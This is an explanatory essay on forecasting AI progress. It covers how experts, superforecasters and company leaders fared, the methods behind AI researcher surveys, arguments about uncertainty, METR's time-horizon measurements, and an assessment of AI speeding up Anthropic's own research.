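Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued in a March 2025 article that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Some readers accused him of believing AI companies' hype. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked that article and his later forecasts against what had happened by October 2026, and compared them with other people's forecasts.

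Many of the forecasts came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy who make forecasts every month (Tetlock and Karger, 2025). The panel's organisers put the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly of geopolitical events over short periods.

Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, again well above the average forecast, but AI scored 53% a year earlier.

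Forecasts of the time horizon were also too low. Most panellists expected AI to complete three-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published that June, all groups still forecast only three to four hours for the end of the year. As of October, Todd's forecast of six hours looked about right.

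Revenue again grew faster than most people had expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's median forecast was $225 billion for the leading companies combined, and revenue was the only measure on which he thought he might have been too optimistic.

According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. A listener who assumed that whatever they promised in six months would take six to eighteen months would have done well.

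Todd gave two reasons for his own errors. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and he had often guessed halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one, but the faster trend continued. Second, he had expected benchmark scores to rise by equal steps. While scores are low, a rise from 2% to 4% can take about as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%, so people who keep expecting two-point gains soon forecast scores that are too low.

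Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, but the panel recorded them before anyone knew the results. A bigger limitation is that the misses have a common cause. Models improved faster than people expected, which raised scores in mathematics, programming and long tasks together. Half a dozen benchmark scores that exceeded their forecasts are therefore much weaker evidence of a general bias than half a dozen unrelated misses would be.

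*AI 2027*, a well-known scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, predicted faster progress than has occurred. It described AI taking over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, found in February that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July they had raised this estimate to about 75%, which means a year of progress in the scenario takes sixteen months in reality. But the scenario underestimated revenue, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

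### The mathematics forecasts

Forecasts of AI have been furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences answered a survey that asked when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's solution, with a computer-checked proof, to the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, one of the problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. By October, Todd noted, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

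People who gave probabilities did little better. The median expert on Tetlock and Karger's panel gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, rising to 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Todd put the chance of a solution by December 2027 at 7%. He had expected a larger gap between AI's ability to answer hard questions with known answers and its ability to come up with new ideas.

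Opinion remained sceptical almost until the solution appeared. In the summer of 2026, The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* described the six remaining Millennium problems as being as far out of reach for AI as for people, though it reported that OpenAI researcher Noam Brown thought more computing power might change this. In July 2025, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt had predicted rapid progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of claims about AI, called the prediction "pure fantasy".

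Even very good forecasters have sometimes underestimated AI progress. The researcher Ajeya Cotra, who came third among the 421 people in the AI Digest survey, predicted in January 2026 that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra's review of ten such forecasts five months before they were due, treats this one as overtaken by events or at least in doubt. Cotra's forecast for the 50% time horizon already looked too low by early March.

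One event happening after people gave it a 7% or 10% chance does not prove that they were badly calibrated, since about one in ten such events should happen. A median of 2054 also leaves some chance of 2026. But a 28-year error in the median is hard to dismiss when so many other forecasts of AI's abilities were wrong in the same direction.

The exact wording of a question also affects how forecasts are scored. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium problem?* (2024), 17 forecasters gave a median of December 2035. The rules require the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Peer review of a major proof can take years, so an AI could find a correct proof earlier than forecast while the question remains open.

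### Promises that came due

Some company leaders and prominent scientists have instead expected AI to advance faster than it did. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The number of American radiologists grew by 17%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said AI agents would join the workforce that year.

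AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts all three as misses. By September 2026 it had settled five forecasts, only one of which had come true. That one was the subject of a bet between Yudkowsky and another researcher, Paul Christiano, on whether an AI would earn a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A Google DeepMind system reached the gold standard that year. The site selects the "loudest" predictions, so its score of one in five does not show how accurate forecasters are in general. Some of its grades are also debatable. For example, it judged Hinton by how many radiologists have jobs, but his quoted claim was about how well AI would read scans.

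In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* doubted that this was true even inside Anthropic. *2025 in AI predictions* also marked the forecast false, and noted that line counts are a poor measure of who did the work. AI does now write most of the code at the leading companies, so the prediction fits Todd's rule that company leaders are roughly right about what will happen but wrong about how soon.

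The same review marked a cautious forecast by Marcus as correct, though he was wrong about mathematics at almost the same time. He had predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would manage more than four of the tasks on a list he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage.

Forecasts of small economic effects have mostly held. Todd wrote in early 2025 that most of the economy would "continue pretty much as normal for a while". Most forecasters agreed, and by October 2026 AI had not greatly affected GDP or employment. Altman had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level office jobs by May 2026, and said that month that he was "delighted to be wrong". The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions* also reported that the Yale Budget Lab had found no major shifts in the occupations most exposed to AI.

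### From short forecasts to long ones

Epoch AI checked whether participants in the AI Digest survey who expected HLMI by 2030 had forecast benchmark scores more accurately than those who expected it later. The second group did very slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance, so the survey doesn't show that people who expect human-level AI soon have been better forecasters.

People can have long timelines for different reasons. Some expect benchmark scores to rise slowly, and the last two years are strong evidence against that view. Others expect scores to rise quickly but think benchmarks are a poor guide to what AI can do in a real job. High scores are little evidence against this second view, but fast-growing revenue is some evidence against it, since companies do not usually pay so much for tools they cannot use.

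Naam, who argues against an intelligence explosion, published evidence of this second kind in November 2026. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared benchmark trends with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about their own staff's use of AI. The tasks that AI completed reliably inside the companies were much shorter than *AI 2027* or the benchmark from METR, which measures time horizons, would suggest. Benchmark designers need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and much real work is less clear-cut. Success in mathematics is limited as evidence in the same way, because a computer can check a proof.

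Skill at short-range forecasting does not necessarily carry over to long-range forecasting. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study found that superforecasters could judge events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days ahead. That is little evidence that they can forecast 2050, and they predicted recent AI progress less accurately than the experts did.

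A forecaster can also understand the causes of progress well and still get the date wrong. In 2020 Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train a human-level AI and when companies would have that much, which gave a forecast centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra with foreseeing that more computing power would drive the AI boom, but judges the date about twenty years too late. Human-level AI has not arrived, so this judgment compares Cotra's date with newer forecasts.

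The failed dates of the 1960s are weak evidence about what comes next. Forecasts of human-level AI by 1985, 2000 or 2010 were wrong whether it arrives next year, in 2045 or never, so their failure doesn't show that a forecast of 2045 is wrong. But it does give us a reason to distrust dates based mainly on an expert's impression of the field, such as Simon's forecast of twenty years and Aaronson's guess of centuries or millennia.

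## How sure can anyone be about a distant date?

Suppose two people each give human-level AI an even chance of arriving within forty years, which makes 2066 their median. One is confident and gives an 80% chance to arrival between 30 and 53 years from now. The other is unsure and gives an 80% chance to arrival between 8 and 200 years from now. Suppose also that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, so that a wait of more than double the median is as likely as a wait of less than half of it. The confident person then puts the chance of arrival within ten years at less than one in a billion, while the unsure person puts it at about 13%. A government could ignore human-level AI for a decade if it believed the first person, but not if it believed the second, even though their medians are the same.

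### When experts judge well

In the talk *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong (2012) used the psychologist James Shanteau's work on which tasks experts do well. Three conditions mattered most to the argument: the experts agree with one another, they can break the problem into parts, and, above all, they get feedback. Astronomers meet all three when they predict eclipses, which they can do centuries ahead, as MIRI pointed out.

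Some forecasts about AI also get quick feedback. In April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what the time horizon would be at the end of the year. METR published a new measurement on 8 May, before the survey closed, so anyone who had guessed badly could find out within weeks and do better on the next question of the same kind.

Someone who forecasts HLMI for 2047 gets no such practice, because HLMI can arrive for the first time only once. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) noted that the field has no settled AGI forecasts to check anyone's calibration against. They also found that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

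Even the arrival of AGI might not settle whose forecast was right. In October 2026, Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% said it already existed, while 52% thought it required a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, but it shows that a forecast of "AGI by 2026" could count as correct or badly wrong, depending on who judges it.

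Forecasters can break the problem into parts, though Armstrong found that surprisingly few had tried. In 2012 he thought the best timelines were for whole-brain emulation, scanning a brain in detail and running a copy of it on a computer. His colleague Anders Sandberg had split that project into stages and simulated how long they might take under three scenarios. The resulting dates were spread over the whole century. Armstrong concluded that less careful forecasts should be at least as uncertain.

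### Four surveys of AI researchers

The best-known source of dates is a series of surveys that AI Impacts has run since 2016 among people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported the largest, with 2,778 respondents, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the latest, which researchers answered in December 2024, though the results did not appear until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, gives the latest survey's main dates.

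| Survey | Respondents | All tasks: 50% chance by | All occupations: 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | more than 60 years later |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The tasks column gives the date for HLMI, and the occupations column gives the date by which machines could do every job better and more cheaply than people. Since jobs consist of tasks, the two dates should be close together, but in 2023 they were 69 years apart. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi asked whether respondents really expected AI to outperform people at everything, including AI research, yet still be unable to automate every job for two more generations.

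Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap, but they suggested several possible causes. Respondents were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption only in the question about tasks. Before the question about all occupations, they had considered four jobs, including surgeon and lorry driver, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of hard cases may have made them more cautious. Some may also have thought that companies had to have adopted the machines, although they were told to consider only what would be feasible. Sarma and colleagues made this mistake in their report, which described the occupations question as one about economic deployment.

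A smaller change of wording also moved the date a long way. Half the respondents gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. These are two ways of describing the same curve, but the 50% point was 34 years away for the first group and 17 for the second. Grace and colleagues did not know which wording was more accurate, so they weighted both equally. The headline year of 2047 therefore combines estimates of roughly 2040 and 2057.

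Dates also changed quickly from one survey to the next. Between 2022 and 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, the date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for all occupations 48. AI Impacts had widened the survey from two publication venues to six, but this did not noticeably affect the answers. Some forecasters who follow AI full time have changed their minds just as quickly. In autumn 2026 Kokotajlo said that the intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 "after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

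Surprising news can justify a large revision to a forecast. Sarma and colleagues observed that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and they thought this agreement between independent methods strengthened the evidence. But the methods are less independent than this implies, because the forecasters see the same AI releases and read one another's forecasts.

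Other answers suggest that respondents had not thought hard about the date. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than everyone else. When asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about its timing, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot". Yet among those who gave a year for a 50% chance of HLMI, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 7 to 50 years away.

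Another weakness of the 2024 survey is its sample. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, and about 10% of recipients replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because these companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts found its names.

### From answers to a headline year

The years in the table are calculated from respondents' answers, not taken directly from them. Each person gave three points, such as a 10% chance in 5 years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 50. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and then combined the curves. Adamczewski (2024) redid both steps with the 2023 data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

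When Adamczewski replaced AI Impacts' fitted curves with ones that matched every point exactly, the combined result hardly changed. AI Impacts had used gamma distributions, a family of curves with only two adjustable numbers, which often cannot pass through three points. For example, one respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%.

How the curves are combined matters much more. Averaging the years is no use because a few people give enormous numbers. Respondents' average answer for when HLMI would be 90% likely was about 457,000 years, while the median was 50. Grace and colleagues instead averaged the probabilities that people gave to each year, and Adamczewski took the median probability.

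To see the difference, imagine that five researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 0%, 1%, 5%, 60% and 90%. The average is 31% and the median is 5%. For early years, a confident minority raises the average but not the median. For late years, a minority of doubters holds the average down. Taking medians therefore makes early arrival and very late arrival both look less likely:

| Question and method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
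|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, average | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, average | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Reasonable choices can put the 50% year anywhere from 2047 to 2110 without changing any of the researchers' answers. The original paper gives 2116 for occupations, slightly different from Adamczewski's 2110. Adamczewski had very little confidence that the median was the better method. If you cannot tell which researchers are right, a good reason to prefer the average is that it treats each of them as equally likely to be.

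Adamczewski was much surer that nobody should reduce the survey's results to a single year. He recommended giving two points on the curve and showing how much respondents disagreed. When he combined the questions, a quarter of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

### Armstrong's range

Armstrong gave his own forecast while answering a question after the 2012 talk. He said his 80% range was "something like 5 to 100 years", and that he had not fully formalised it.

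The median of a range like this depends on the distribution we assume. If the logarithm of the waiting time follows a normal distribution, with a 10% chance below 5 years and 10% above 100, the median is the square root of 5 × 100, or about 22 years, which falls in early 2035. There is about a 25% chance of arrival within 10 years and a 25% chance of a wait longer than 50. The most likely arrival date is about six years after the talk, in 2018. If we instead spread the remaining 80% evenly between 5 and 100 years, the median moves to 2065 and the chance of arrival within 10 years falls to 14%. The survey's dates depend less on the choice of distribution because respondents gave three points each.

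The first of these curves also helps explain the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. It puts the chance of arrival before December 2026 at about 35%. Someone who adopted it in 2012 and has since learned only that human-level AI has not arrived must rule out the years that have passed and rescale the rest, which moves the median from 2035 to about 2050. AI is still about 24 years away, even though this person has reasoned well. In 2016 Open Philanthropy noticed that the median forecast had in fact been receding by about one year per calendar year. A forecaster with a wide enough range should expect this as long as no other evidence comes in.

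The date for HLMI in the AI Impacts surveys moved earlier each time, although the passage of time alone should have pushed it later, so researchers must have seen more progress than they expected. Anyone who expects the next survey to give an earlier date again has a reason to move their own date earlier now.

### Does uncertainty favour a late date?

Armstrong urged people to be less certain about when human-level AI will arrive. An audience member asked whether he meant that it is probably a long way off, as people sometimes argue because nobody knows the date. Armstrong replied that uncertainty should increase in both directions, because a crucial insight might arrive tomorrow.

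The two people with a median of forty years show why he was right. The one with the wider range sees a 23% chance of waiting over a century, where the other sees almost none, but also sees a much higher chance that AI will arrive in the next ten years. For someone who expects AI very soon, greater uncertainty mostly adds later dates, because there is so little time for it to come earlier. A person with a median of three years and an 80% range from seven months to fifteen years should put the chance of waiting more than a decade at 17%. Uncertainty therefore counts against confidence in any date, near or distant.

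"Not for a century" is a confident forecast. Someone who is 90% sure that human-level AI will not arrive in the next hundred years gives it an average chance of about 0.1% a year. To justify such a low chance for every year of the century, they would need to know of an obstacle that nobody is likely to remove. As Yudkowsky argued to Aaronson, not knowing how to build such an AI is not enough.

A better argument for a late date is that most proposed technologies do not arrive in any given decade. Someone who distrusts all the specific evidence about AI could therefore expect a long wait. But this argument relies on a claim about the history of technology, and anyone who makes it has to defend the choice of comparison. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argued that much of the dispute about AI concerns questions of this kind, such as how technology develops over long periods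 and how far ahead anyone can predict it. They divided both those who expect AI to transform society and those who doubt it into more and less confident groups, and stressed how much the believers who call the change inevitable have to prove. A sceptic who rules it out for a century has to prove about as much.

### Multiplying the steps

In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, the physicist and writer Nielsen (2011) tried to work out which probabilities a person could defend without claiming knowledge that nobody had. He divided Vinge's scenario into three steps: people build human-level AI within a hundred years (A), those machines rapidly make themselves much more intelligent (B), and the world changes beyond recognition (C). If each step requires the one before it, the chance of the Singularity is the chance of A, times the chance of B if A happens, times the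 chance of C if B happens.

Nielsen thought a reasonable person could put the first two chances anywhere between 10% and 90%, and the third between 20% and 90%. A sceptic who chose the lowest numbers would get 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.2%, and an enthusiast who chose the highest would get just over 70%. For people with more moderate opinions, he narrowed the ranges to 20–80%, 20–80% and 30–80%, which gives a combined chance of roughly 1% to 50%.

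Nielsen would not take seriously anyone who put the chance of human-level AI within a century at 1%, because that would require a deep understanding of how human thought works and how it differs from what computers do. He also objected to 99%, since there could be unknown bottlenecks, and civilisation had at least a few per cent chance of a major setback. As evidence that people are too sure of themselves, he cited a 1960 experiment in which people were right only 80% of the time when they said they were 100% certain they could spell a word.

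Multiplying the probabilities of each step can make the total too low, and the error grows with the number of steps. Ten steps at 80% each come to only 11%, so someone who is slightly too cautious about every step will be far too cautious about the whole. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. In 2015, for example, the statistician Nate Silver divided the contest for the Republican nomination into six stages, gave Donald Trump about even odds at each, and arrived at about a 2% chance that he would win. But a candidate who has survived four stages has shown strengths that should raise the odds for the fifth. Similarly, if people build human-level AI, several current doubts about AI will have proved wrong, which should raise the odds of later steps.

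A chain also leaves out other ways of reaching the same result. Nielsen assumed that only machines that had rapidly improved themselves could transform the world, but millions of copies of a human-level AI might do so without that improvement. Suppose the chances of his three steps are 80%, 50% and 80%, which multiply to 32%. If human-level AI that does not improve itself still has a 40% chance of transforming the world, that adds 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 16%, for a total of 48%. A chain that omits a necessary step can instead make the total too high.

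### Near and far thinking

Robin Hanson offered a psychological reason why people are so sure about distant events. In blog posts from about 2008, he distinguished "near" thinking, which is concrete, detailed and practical, from "far" thinking, which is abstract and relies on a few broad categories. A person can think in the far style and still conclude that AI will arrive soon, because the terms describe styles of thought, not forecasts. Hanson argued that people thinking in the far style trust simple theories too much. He also argued that they choose opinions partly to impress others, since being wrong about 2100 has no consequences for them today.

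The historian Henry Adams, for example, trusted a simple theory about the distant future. As Fisher and Severini recount, he started from the rate at which coal extraction was doubling and extended the pattern to human thought. In 1909 he predicted that by 2025 or earlier, progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity".

Hanson drew on experiments by the psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope. In one, people sorted items for a camping trip into fewer, broader groups when they imagined going in the distant future than when they imagined going soon. In 2006 Liberman, Trope and Shiri Nussbaum reported that people were more confident in predictions based on a general theory when they were about a more distant time. In 2015 Courtney Soderberg and colleagues combined 267 experiments and found that distance had a medium-sized effect on how abstractly people think. But the "distant"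 future in such experiments is typically months or a year away, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about forecasts for the 2060s.

The AI Impacts surveys fit Hanson's account. Between 2022 and 2023, respondents moved their dates for 32 specific tasks earlier by an average of one year, though 11 of the dates moved later. Over the same year, their date for AI that can do every task moved by 13 years. Far thinking could explain the larger shift, but a date decades away also has more room to move than one five years off.

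## Why do some forecasters expect superhuman AI within a few years?

People who expect superhuman AI before about 2030 usually start by observing that AI completes longer and harder tasks every year, at a fairly regular rate. They add that AI companies are handing more and more of their research to AI. If that speeds up the research, the next AI arrives sooner and speeds it up again, which is the feedback loop Good described in 1965. Hanson, Kurzweil and Naam argued about this loop without measurements, but forecasters got some rough ones in 2026.

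### What a time horizon measures

METR needed some tasks easy enough for GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent paragraph, and others hard enough for the best models of 2025. It combined three benchmarks, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. One has 66 small steps of software work that each take a person 1 to 30 seconds. The longest tasks come from RE-Bench, whose machine-learning problems can take an expert eight hours.

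Once METR knows how long each task takes a skilled person, it gives the tasks to an AI and fits a curve to the successes and failures:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the AI's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The horizon is measured in the time a person needs, so an AI with a three-hour horizon may finish a three-hour task in minutes.

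According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, had a 50% horizon of about 30 seconds. The horizon was 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, it doubled about every five months.

Horizons are much shorter if the AI has to be reliable. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those figures imply a *β* of about 0.6, which means the model would succeed 95% of the time only on tasks that take a person about two minutes or less.

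The measurements also rest on few tasks. The Decoder mentions a sample of 14, and METR thought the upper limit for Opus 4.5, more than 20 hours, was probably noise. *How to game the METR plot* notes that METR's main set of tasks has public descriptions. A company could train a model on similar problems, such as those in cybersecurity contests, and lengthen its horizon without making it much better at anything else. METR (2026) released a new version with more tasks in January. Most models' horizons stayed within the old margins of error, but the recent trend looked steeper.

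### Has progress sped up?

METR originally estimated that horizons double about every seven months. With the new version, the doubling time is about four months for models released in 2024 and 2025, and about three months for those released in 2025 alone.

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI tested whether progress had accelerated. For each of four measures of AI ability, researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well each curve predicted the later data. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date.

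Two straight lines, one for older models and one for reasoning models, best described three of the measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score; an index of mathematics benchmarks; and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. A single line fit all three poorly. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

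Progress had not accelerated on the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML. WeirdML gives a model five attempts and no outside tools, and companies have not trained their models for those conditions. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can mark the answers. Companies train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, so this training should help most in those subjects.

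The faster trend may not last. Reinforcement learning used little computing power at first, so companies could multiply the amount several times over without spending much. They cannot keep doing that once it takes up a large share of their computers, and progress might then fall back to the older rate. Epoch AI's data do not show whether this will happen, because several of the accelerating curves fitted nearly as well as the two straight lines. The results are consistent with either a single change of pace or continuing acceleration.

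### Extending the trend

In April 2026, AI reached an 80% time horizon of three hours. A working month is about 167 hours, or 56 times as long, and 56 is 2 multiplied by itself about 5.8 times. The horizon therefore has to double 5.8 times. At 3.5 months a doubling, that takes 20 months, which leads to late December 2027. At 7 months a doubling, it takes 41 months and leads to September 2029. The same method gives dates for other lengths of task:

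| 80% time horizon | Doublings from April 2026 | At 3.5 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working week (40 hours) | 3.7 | May 2027 | June 2028 |
| One working month (167 hours) | 5.8 | December 2027 | September 2029 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 9.4 | January 2029 | October 2031 |

At the faster rate, raising the standard from a month to a year delays the date by only twelve or thirteen months, so people who trust the trend tend to expect superhuman AI soon even if they set a demanding standard.

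But no one knows what time horizon, if any, would show that AI can automate research. In *AI 2027*'s successor models, the AI Futures Project, a small research group that Kokotajlo runs, used time horizons to predict when AI could replace a company's programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) said a huge weakness of this method was that it was unclear which horizon would be long enough, or whether any finite one would be. It also said that people disagree strongly about whether the horizon will double faster over time. One reason to expect faster doublings is that someone who can run a one-year project needs few new skills to run a two-year one.

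The benchmark also can't measure very long horizons, because its longest task takes a person about 30 hours, as Todd noted in the spring in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. From other scores, Todd estimated that Claude Mythos Preview would have a 50% horizon of around 40 hours, which is already longer than any task in the benchmark. A one-month horizon is more than five times as long as the longest task.

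### AI's share of AI research

The companies' own figures suggest that AI already does much of the work of building AI. By mid-2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code going into Anthropic's software, the technology site Tom's Hardware reported. Its success rate on the hardest and vaguest coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

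None of these figures shows how much sooner the next model will arrive. Anthropic's engineers were each producing eight times as much code as in earlier years, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines, not their quality.

Anthropic's employees report that AI speeds up their work a lot, but their estimates are hard to interpret. In an April 2026 survey, they estimated that it made them about four times as fast on average. By October, those using the best internal model estimated about twelve times, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR collected the October figure from informal polls in a chat program, where people voted with emoji. In an experiment that METR published in February, AI made software developers only 1.04 to 1.2 times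 as fast. That result is probably too low, because developers who expected AI to help them most were less willing to take part and risk having to work without it.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains what the April figure would mean if it were literally true. Anthropic would be just as happy to give up all its AI tools if every technical employee instead worked at four times normal speed, including in meetings and while thinking. The piece describes this as very unlikely, but says it would be a reason to expect superhuman AI much sooner.

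AI can speed up a job only as much as the job's slow parts allow. Suppose a researcher spends half the week writing code, and AI makes that half ten times faster. The week's work now takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of a week, so the researcher is about 1.8 times as fast. If the other half includes waiting for a large experiment to run, more help with code won't shorten that wait. Faster coding does let people test ideas they would once have skipped. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts an Anthropic researcher telling METR that colleagues used to drop some experiments because each took a day or two to set up. But the extra experiments may not yield any useful ideas.

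To learn whether research has sped up, we therefore have to look at how quickly the models themselves improve.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, four METR researchers examined this question inside Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training and computing power, and staffing figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

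The published part of the case depends mostly on Anthropic's version of the ECI. Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

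METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause Anthropic's progress to accelerate. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October, though other causes had probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. METR called this judgment substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

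AI was mostly helping people do research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life". METR saw no bottleneck in ideas, data or computing power that would stop further progress within twelve months, but said its opinion on this had changed several times as it learned more.

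Hardly any outsiders can check these conclusions, because Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it relies on them for access, and one team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project.

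METR also appears to have assessed Anthropic's claims independently. In May, it judged that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support the claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic's public risk report of August put the speed-up from AI at less than double. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below double and called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

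Other companies' results are the best reason to doubt that AI research as a whole has doubled its pace. When METR fitted the trend to models from every developer, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Two weeks later, OpenAI reported only a small increase in its rate of progress on a similar measure, according to Mother Jones.

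The doubling also applies to work that can be graded by computer or against clear rules. It may not extend to choosing a research direction, which people still mostly do.

Even so, this is better evidence about the feedback loop than any of the early writers had. Hanson and Naam had argued that each improvement would be harder than the last, but progress at Anthropic seems to have sped up anyway. For an explosion, the speed-up itself has to keep growing. Research that doubled its speed and stayed there would only halve the waiting time.

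### The AI Futures Project changes its dates

In December 2025, eight months after its *AI 2027* scenario, the AI Futures Project published a new model that forecast the full automation of coding about three years later than its previous model had. The forecast changed mainly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

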